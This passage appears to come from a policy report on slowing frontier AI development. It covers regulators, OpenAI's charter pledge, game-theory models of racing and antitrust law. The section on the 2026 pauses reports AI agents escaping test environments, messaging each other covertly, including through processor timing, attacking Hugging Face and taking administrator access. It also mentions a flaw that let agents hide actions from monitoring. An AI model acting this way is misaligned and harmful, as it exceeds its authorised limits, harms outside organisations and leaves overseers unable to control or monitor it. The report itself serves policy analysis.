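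Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. His argument is a good reason to be suspicious of laws that companies draft, but it also supports having officials write stricter ones.

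Le Pogam also worries that officials could abuse a power to shut down AI systems. The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, courts could review it, and Congress would receive a copy. Each safeguard takes time, and there may be little of it if a model is dangerous.

### Officials who know less than the companies

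A more serious problem is that regulators know less than the companies they regulate. Boeing's employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX because they knew the aircraft better than officials did. AI changes faster than aircraft, and the company that makes a frontier model usually has the best evidence about it. 80,000 Hours thinks it possible that Chinese spies have more extensive access to American models than the American government has.

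Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. This would help with inspection, and whistleblowers could report what the evaluators missed. But an evaluator chosen and paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can replace it. Similarly, New York's garages passed cars that should have failed partly because car owners could take their business elsewhere. A public agency could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all the developers.

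Regulators' lack of expertise weakens some rules more than others. A regulator needs expert judgment to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but much less to check how many chips a company is running or whether it has waited 90 days. Simple limits will sometimes delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. But while officials are still learning, simple limits may slow the race more than precise ones that only the companies understand, because officials can enforce them.

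### Rivals that the law can't reach

A national law also does not bind foreign developers. In his November essay Amodei estimated that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One 90-day delay would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Foreign competition therefore limits how long a country acting alone can slow its companies, but it is a weak objection to incident reports, audits and better security, which need not take much time. It can still stop a law from passing, because a government that believes it is racing other countries has less interest in slowing its companies. Rendall and colleagues warn that trying to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom in regulation as well as in safety practices.

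## Promises to hold back, and what companies have done

No American law yet limits how fast companies develop AI, so any limit has to come from the companies themselves. They have made several commitments that depend on what rivals do. Some are promises to hold back, and others reserve the right to stop holding back.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The company was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety.

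The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how this could help. At full enmity, a leader with a capability of 0.8 and a rival at 0.6 can have a safety level of only 0.2 without falling behind. If that rival drops out and the next one is at 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.3. With no other rival, it could be completely safe. The promise would therefore help most if OpenAI is a close second and everyone else is far behind.

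The charter's example of when OpenAI would step aside is if the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but OpenAI would work out the details case by case. Success means building AGI, which the charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify who would estimate those odds, decide whether the project is ahead of OpenAI, and judge its values and attitude to safety, so these decisions fall to OpenAI's own leaders, who have the most to lose by stepping aside.

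Anthropic is an obvious candidate. If OpenAI believed Amodei's January forecast that AI might be one to two years from building its own successor, and thought Anthropic would get there first, the example in the charter might nearly apply. But OpenAI could reply that it expects to get there first, or that an AI that can build its successor still isn't AGI. It could also doubt Anthropic's values, as Amodei doubted the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders when he left.

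Two years is also a long time in an industry where a leading model stays ahead for a median of about seven weeks. It would be hard to tell that far in advance which of several close competitors will finish first. If OpenAI waited until the order was clear, it might have little time left to help.

The charter also doesn't specify what assistance would involve. OpenAI could lend computing power, share its research or send staff, but some of this might only speed up the leading project unless the two agreed to use it for safety. The promise also gives other companies a reason to hurry, because OpenAI would stop competing with a company that got close enough to building AGI and start helping it. The condition that the project be safety-conscious reduces this problem, but only if whoever judges this is strict.

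OpenAI has never announced that another project meets the condition. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, asked the company to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out. The coalition did not ask OpenAI to step aside for any other project.

### What is left of the promise

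In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI described the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The clause survived because two state attorneys general insisted on it. Delaware's attorney general made it a condition that the new company use the charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company to publish the charter as a description of those principles.

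Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as an important concession, but pointed out that the promise would not legally bind the new company unless OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which it had not done. The attorneys general can still act if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them, but a competitor that had counted on OpenAI's help has no obvious way to make OpenAI provide it.

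Even the directors' duty is unclear. When they make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' profits, but this rule doesn't apply to their other decisions. Giving up the race might or might not count as a safety and security decision, and *Not For Private Gain* notes that OpenAI has not publicly described how it interprets "safety and security". If the phrase covers only the testing and release of OpenAI's own models, the directors could weigh the mission against shareholders' losses, which might be hundreds of billions of dollars.

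The promise has also become less prominent. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI without mentioning the promise. He expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Such cooperation could be more useful than the charter's promise, because several companies could stop together, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to let anyone else finish first. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so Euronews (2026) went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But in its policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work.

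Under another arrangement that depended on AGI, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) noted that this clause appeared to end on 27 April, the day after Altman published his principles. A promise that depends on AGI is easy to make while AGI seems distant. As AGI gets closer, the companies have more reason to argue about its definition or renegotiate the promise.

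### Clauses that point the other way

Developers' safety policies contain conditional commitments of the opposite kind, which let a company relax its precautions if its rivals don't take them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. Since April 2025 it has allowed OpenAI to lower a requirement if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more careful than the other developer. Google DeepMind similarly warned in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

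Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense for a company that thinks pausing would only give the lead to a more reckless competitor. But no company has a significant lead in a close race, which is when the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan suggest companies most need restraint.

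A rule like OpenAI's won't start a race to the bottom between two companies that both follow it. Suppose each has safeguards at level 10 and may loosen them only after a competitor has looser ones, while staying at least one level above that competitor. Neither of the two can loosen first. But if a newcomer releases a dangerous model with safeguards at level 2, both may drop to 3. The least careful developer can therefore weaken everyone's precautions, although OpenAI's requirement that the overall risk not rise, which OpenAI would judge itself, should limit the drop.

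Part of OpenAI's framework is now legally enforceable, but in a weaker form. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that the new version omits the promise to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of danger. It also applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, while the older framework covers internal use too. A rival that wants to know what OpenAI is legally bound to do would have to rely on the weaker version.

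### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Reserving the right to race if others do can discourage rivals from starting a race, so it isn't necessarily a loophole. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when this threat would be enough to keep two firms that care only about profit from racing.

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The shared disaster becomes possible only once either firm goes above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it races and shrinks at a rate β when its rival does. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

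Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. They can race, or they can pace, which here means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. Let the chance of disaster above the threshold be a constant λ per year, and let the firms discount future profits at a rate r. For every dollar of current annual profit,

pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)),

racing together is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

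Pacing is worth more to both firms if λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the growth they give up by going slower. If safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.02, this cutoff is 0.01, or about a 1% chance of disaster per year.

But one firm can't get the benefits of mutual pacing by slowing down alone. If its rival keeps racing, the rival's technology will still go above the threshold, and a disaster would still ruin both. A firm that is ahead can delay the danger by slowing down, but only until the rival catches up. Meanwhile, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If the rival slowed down too, the firm would get (1 − g)β of that growth back, because the rival would take less of its business. Slowing down against a rival that never does is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

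With α at 0.10 and β at 0.08, this second cutoff is 0.05. The table uses a discount rate of 10% and shows one case in each of the model's three regions.

| Chance of disaster per year above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11.1 | 11.8 | Racing only |
| 3% | 11.1 | 9.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 7% | 11.1 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

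Between 1% and 5%, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, the leader's rival always races. Slowing down leaves the leader only 1.5% worse off than racing would, but that is enough to make it race.

In the model, firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever if the other ever stops pacing. The companies' competitor clauses resemble this threat only loosely. A firm in the model punishes a partner for breaking an arrangement that benefits both, but under the clauses, a developer that never agreed to anything can release the others from their promises.

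The model also suggests a different promise from the one in OpenAI's charter. In the equilibrium with pacing, a leader that isn't too far above the threshold waits while the follower races until the two are level. Under the charter, the follower stops racing and helps the leader. A profit-seeking follower would find the charter's promise hard to accept, because it would give up its own growth while its rival kept the lead.

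Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2% and 1% per year. Pacing then means giving up less growth, so a smaller danger is enough to justify it. But the model assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, and that the firms agree about the danger, although a single optimist can be enough to start a race. It also includes only two firms, fewer than the AI industry has.

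### When rivals can't see what a firm has built

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm develop technology in secret and use it only after a fixed delay. Its rival doesn't learn of the progress until then. If the delay is six months and g is 0.5, a firm that starts racing while its rival paces can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo that lead.

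With the numbers in the table, pacing survives a delay of up to about seven years if the chance of disaster is 3% a year, about three years if it is 2%, and seven months if it is 1.2%. The growth rates in the table are very slow for AI. If every rate were ten times as high, including the chance of disaster, the limits would be a tenth as long, and seven months would become three weeks. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, though two firms that both expect a race can still end up in one.

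Outside evaluators could shorten the delay if they worked inside the companies and told competitors about progress before a release. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had begun embedded assessments with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Competitors deciding whether to keep pacing would need to know how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are and how fast it is improving them, and an assessor who learned this could help them only if allowed to share it.

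### The incidents behind the pauses of 2026

Developers held back several times in 2026 without a government order. The main cause was the Hugging Face attack, which followed weeks of warning signs at OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain.

In May, models in training learned to exploit their environment to get onto the internet. From 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an improvised board. OpenAI staff noticed the messages that month but didn't understand their significance. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to an evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, unintentionally erasing the message board, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face the following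 weekend. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private software. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI didn't realise its models were responsible until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. During the evaluations, OpenAI had not been running the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning. The episode had more to do with several decisions to carry on than with one decision to trade safety for speed. Competition may have made staff more reluctant to stop, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

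OpenAI then slowed down in August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Four days after restarting the run, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the critical level for cybersecurity.

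OpenAI paused for a second time on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes one experiment in which agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in processor timing. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, cut its training off from the live internet and resumed on 1 October.

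In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. By the end of August, it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had delayed models before. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. He didn't say which models or why.

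### What rivals did meanwhile

Competitors didn't visibly wait for OpenAI. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. During the 11 days of OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. But developers take months to prepare such models, so these releases don't show that anyone sped up because OpenAI had stopped. The amount of computing power competitors used for training during the pause would be better evidence, but they don't publish it.

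OpenAI held back a particular model and stopped risky training for a time, but it kept releasing products. Its *Recent news* lists "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone" on 7 October and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

Customers did not obviously punish OpenAI for pausing, either. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that the company's revenue grew by roughly 50% between the second and third quarters, when it announced both pauses. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter, so OpenAI paused while it was behind commercially. These figures are evidence against the idea that any pause is ruinous. However, OpenAI's revenue in those months came mostly from models it had already finished, and nobody knows how much it would have earned without the pauses. Any loss might also appear later, when a delayed model would have gone on sale.

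The pauses were short compared with the median lead of seven weeks. Eleven days is less than a quarter of that lead, and the August and September pauses together lasted 25 days, about half of it. A company that can accept pauses this short might still refuse the 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require.

The companies' motives also make it harder to see the pauses as mutual restraint. OpenAI paused because its own agents had escaped, attacked another company and got into OpenAI's internal systems. It would have had good reason to fix this even without competitors, and it didn't make its pause depend on theirs. The pause therefore looks more like a response to its own safety failure than a sign that it trusted competitors to hold back. Still, OpenAI tightened its safeguards while others were releasing models, whereas its competitor clause would have allowed it to loosen them had a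 rival's safeguards been weak enough.

The September pause also illustrates the problem of hidden progress. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that had paused in response and relied on public announcements would have waited an extra three weeks while OpenAI trained its models. Competitors also couldn't be sure the repairs had worked. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

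The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company will give up sales for safety. But, as with Meta's delay of Muse, customers have their own reasons to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions, so releasing it early might have been bad business. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that mainly endangers people other than its customers when a competitor is only a few weeks behind.

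## Whether competition law allows companies to slow down together

AI companies that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, could limit their missiles by treaty in 1972 because nobody had the authority to stop them. Oil-exporting states also openly agree on how much oil to pump, but managers of American oil companies who did the same could go to prison. A government can prolong the race between AI companies by forbidding them to agree on a common rule, although it could also end the race by imposing one.

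### Six days in September

Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Outlook India summarises them in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

1. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic would do this whatever the others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where necessary.
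3. Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments too, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

Amodei knew that coordination among developers might be illegal. He wanted the government to mediate talks between them, or at least permit the talks through a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune. It isn't clear how much the waiver would cover. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) took Amodei to want permission to discuss joint limits on pace. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) took him to want permission to agree on them, which is a much bigger request.

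Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and would also let evaluators in. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and later said that research probably wouldn't slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

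On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to a July statement about competitive pressure, apparently the employees' letter.

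The plaintiffs argue that competitors aren't allowed to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to companies asking for regulation, or even for an exemption. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether the companies agreed to anything.

### What counts as an agreement

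Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A plaintiff therefore has to show that at least two companies reached an agreement. A court can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even without a signed document. But companies that watch each other and then act alike haven't necessarily agreed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories, because parallel behaviour alone didn't suggest a conspiracy.

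A company that slows down on its own is therefore fairly safe legally. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh reports. Amodei hoped that describing such steps would help other companies, but he didn't make the delay depend on what they did. If Altman had offered to wait six weeks provided Google did too, and Google had accepted, that would look like an agreement, even if the exchange had taken place on social media.

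The September replies fall between these two cases. Altman's promise about evaluators was the most definite, but evaluators don't reduce anyone's output. Nobody said which model they would delay, or for how long. The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement therefore looks weak so far, though private messages between the companies could change that.

A public invitation to collude can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal a pricing truce to its only rival. But the FTC was enforcing the FTC Act, which doesn't let subscribers sue.

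These rules leave some room for pacing without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep pacing without promising each other anything. Real companies would find it hard to settle on the same pace without discussing it, and those discussions could put them at legal risk.

Courts also generally won't enforce an illegal agreement. If one company broke a secret promise to slow down, the others couldn't sue. In this respect they would be in much the same position as states under anarchy, except that the government might also punish them for cooperating.

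### When safety can justify an agreement

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the court has to choose how to judge it. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal outright ("per se"), whatever reasons the companies give. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks a contract to pause development could well fall under the outright ban because it limits output. But judges sometimes don't apply the ban when an arrangement is unfamiliar, or when an industry needs some joint rules to have a product at all. Football teams, for instance, have to agree on the size of the field.

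Even under the rule of reason, a company can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court replied that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. One of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may prevent judges from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

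David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has an answer to this. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, according to the French technology site Clubic. Suppose AI companies would produce services worth $1,000 billion over a decade, with a 10% chance that a disaster wipes out all of it. Their expected output is $900 billion. If a pause costs $20 billion of output but halves the risk, expected output rises to

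0.95 × $980 billion = $931 billion.

This treats safety as a benefit to customers, who are the people competition usually benefits, so a court wouldn't have to trade safety against competition. However, if the pause lowered the risk only to 9%, expected output would fall to about $892 billion. The companies would have to persuade a judge that their estimate of the risk was right, and experts disagree enormously about the risk.

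Lawrence also relies on the ancillary-restraints doctrine, which permits a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Suppose two developers design a three-week test for dangerous hacking ability and agree not to release a model until it has finished the test. That delay has a good chance of being lawful because it serves the project. The defence is much weaker if they agree to release nothing for six months and then look for tests to run, because the delay is then the purpose of the agreement.

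John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have limited their options by talking about a slowdown, when they could have talked about developing safety protocols together and let delays in releases follow from that. This is good legal advice, but it is awkward for Amodei, whose essay is about pace. Renaming the plan also wouldn't help if internal messages showed that the companies mainly wanted the delay.

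### The charge of a cartel

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly that wants an exemption from competition law as a pretext for building a cartel. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes a similar case at length.

Slowing down together could be profitable, because companies might spend less on training, sell existing models for longer and stay ahead of newcomers. But in Gan's model, a near-pause that makes everyone safer also maximises the companies' joint value, so we would expect restraint to be profitable whether or not the companies are sincere. The stronger evidence against Sacks is that Amodei has asked for binding regulation and called it the most effective way to pace development, whereas cartel members usually prefer to avoid outside inspection.

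Roger Alford, formerly the second most senior official in the antitrust division, has a simpler explanation for the request. He says the developers don't want to slow down alone while their rivals go at full speed, which is how a player in a stag hunt reasons. But he warns that if they agreed not to adopt certain safety measures, they could be charged with fixing quality, which means agreeing not to improve their products.

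### Two agreements among carmakers

Carmakers have twice been accused of slowing down together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association over devices that reduce air pollution. The companies had a joint programme to share patents on these devices for free. The government alleged that they had used it since 1953 to avoid competing to install the devices first.

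In 1964, for example, the carmakers allegedly agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. California then approved devices from outside manufacturers, and the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models after all. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, under a consent decree that barred them from conspiring to delay such devices.

The European case involved Volkswagen (with Audi and Porsche), BMW and Daimler. Between 2009 and 2014 they held technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the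 arrangement. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as their standard design for the opening through which drivers fill the tank.

An important difference in the AI developers' favour is that they would be agreeing to hold back capability, whereas the carmakers were accused of holding back protection. But the carmakers' cooperation also looked like joint work on protection, and an outsider could easily have approved of it. Companies that share a safety standard can come to an understanding that none of them will do more than it requires. AI developers can reduce this danger by agreeing only on a minimum and leaving each company free to exceed it.

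### Safer and riskier cooperation

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. Such cooperation includes testing each other's models, sharing reports of incidents and near misses, exchanging safety methods and setting technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. The legal risk increases when companies share prices or release plans, agree on a minimum price for their safest models, or divide the market so that one serves businesses and the other consumers.

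A joint pause is the most difficult case. Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme in which developers stop work on a type of model once tests find a dangerous ability in a model of that type. Felstead examines four versions of this scheme.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
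| Contract | The companies promise each other to pause if any of their models fails | Considerable, with a danger of the outright ban |
| Shared auditor | Each company makes a separate agreement with the same auditor and pauses if anyone's model fails | Uncertain, but the auditor's independence is an argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | The companies obey a law | None |

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a project close to AGI carries a similar risk. OpenAI is allowed to drop out of a race on its own, but it also promised to assist the other project, which would presumably have to agree to the help. Felstead thinks the resulting deal could count as an illegal limit on output.

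The kinds of cooperation that are legally safest do the least to slow a race. Sharing a method for catching rogue agents, for example, makes every company safer without slowing any of them down. To slow down together, companies would also need information about rivals' unreleased models, which competitors shouldn't exchange. An evaluator could limit that exchange by telling each company only whether the others had stayed within a published limit, but a mutual promise to respect the limit would still need a legal justification.

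### How the companies could get permission

The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, in which it tells companies whether it currently intends to sue over a plan they describe. Stanley Woodward, the head of its antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department and the FTC could also publish general guidance, as they did in 2014 for companies that share technical information about cyberattacks. The 2014 guidance didn't cover the pace of development or release dates.

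Private subscribers can sue even when the government has promised not to, so neither a letter nor guidance would have prevented the September lawsuit. Guidance may persuade a judge but isn't binding. Plaintiffs who win get three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a year's slowdown makes the service worth 10% less to them, they lose $240 million and the award is $720 million, or about four days of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. A company could afford that, so the prospect of criminal charges, or of an investigation that takes years and millions of pages of documents, is probably a stronger deterrent.

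Congress could give better protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts already judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. The law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that are transparent, limited in time and tied to a specific danger. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026.

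The president can also act without a new law, because section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets him start a voluntary agreement among competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive means would do. Donald Trump has used this power for munitions and nuclear energy in his second term, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. He is unlikely to use it for a slowdown that he opposes.

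Officials of both parties have been sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that asking for regulation together with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Joe Biden, said legitimate safety work doesn't need one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In the Chamber's November poll, most of the experts opposed an exemption but many wanted guidance. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would instead give legal protection only to companies that regularly release capable open-weight models. This would help newcomers but could also spread dangerous abilities if the required safety checks missed them.

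Kanter is probably right about sharing research, incident reports and tests, but that doesn't settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI. The safest course is to ask for a law, as Amodei does in his November essay. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together, even for rules that restrict competition. Companies that slow down because a statute requires it aren't conspiring. An American law or exemption still wouldn't protect the companies everywhere, since the European Commission could investigate an agreement that affected European customers.

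## How company rivalry and United States–China rivalry feed each other

The rivalry between companies and the rivalry between states can sustain each other, because companies cite competition with China to get what they want from the US government, and the government relies on companies to compete with China. A company that asks Congress to slow everyone down has to answer its own industry's years-old argument that a slower America would let China win.

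### What companies have asked for in China's name

In early 2025 the White House invited ideas for a national AI plan. In its March submission, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). OpenAI wanted relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted work. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over".

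Two months later, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In 2023 he had suggested to the Senate that an agency should license the most powerful models.

Other companies drew different conclusions from the same rivalry. The table compares what they asked for in 2024 and 2025 with what the government then did, including in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

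| Request | The argument about China | What the company stood to gain | Later federal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the data anyway | Protection from lawsuits by authors and newspapers | Not in the plan, though Trump supported the idea in a speech that day |
| OpenAI: relief from state AI laws | State rules slow only Americans | Fewer duties and lower costs | The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
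| OpenAI and Anthropic: more electricity and faster permits | America needs the power to stay ahead | Faster growth | In the plan |
| Anthropic: tighter controls on chip exports | Chips limit what Chinese developers can build | Chinese competitors with less computing power | The plan called for better enforcement, but the government allowed more sales |
| Nvidia: freedom to sell chips in China | Bans push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips | A market that Nvidia put at about $50 billion | Sales of the H20 chip resumed in 2025, and Trump approved the stronger H200 that December |
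| Meta: freedom to publish open models | The world might otherwise build on Chinese models | Less dependence on competitors' platforms | The plan encouraged open models |

Anthropic and Nvidia both said they wanted America to win, yet they asked for opposite policies. Appealing to the rivalry with China doesn't settle their dispute, which depends on whether Chinese developers would keep relying on American chips if they could buy them. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while Chinese companies built up their own chip industry, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. That counts against Nvidia's prediction that Chinese developers would keep relying on American chips, but Beijing had also discouraged companies from buying them.

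### Whether the argument changed policy

A policy that resembles a company's request may not have come from that request. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that Trump rescinded Joe Biden's order on AI safety reporting as one of his first acts in office, and days later told officials to change policies that might hold AI back. The companies submitted their requests weeks after that, among more than 10,000 other submissions.

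Nvidia offers better evidence of influence. In April 2025 the government blocked its H20 sales to China by requiring a licence. It reversed the decision in July, days after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the reversal with a version of Nvidia's argument, saying sales would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. But officials also called the chips part of a bargain over Chinese rare earths, so the government might have allowed the sales without Huang's involvement.

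Appeals to competition with China don't always persuade lawmakers. The Senate almost unanimously rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, despite advertisements for the ban that used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand".

### The critics

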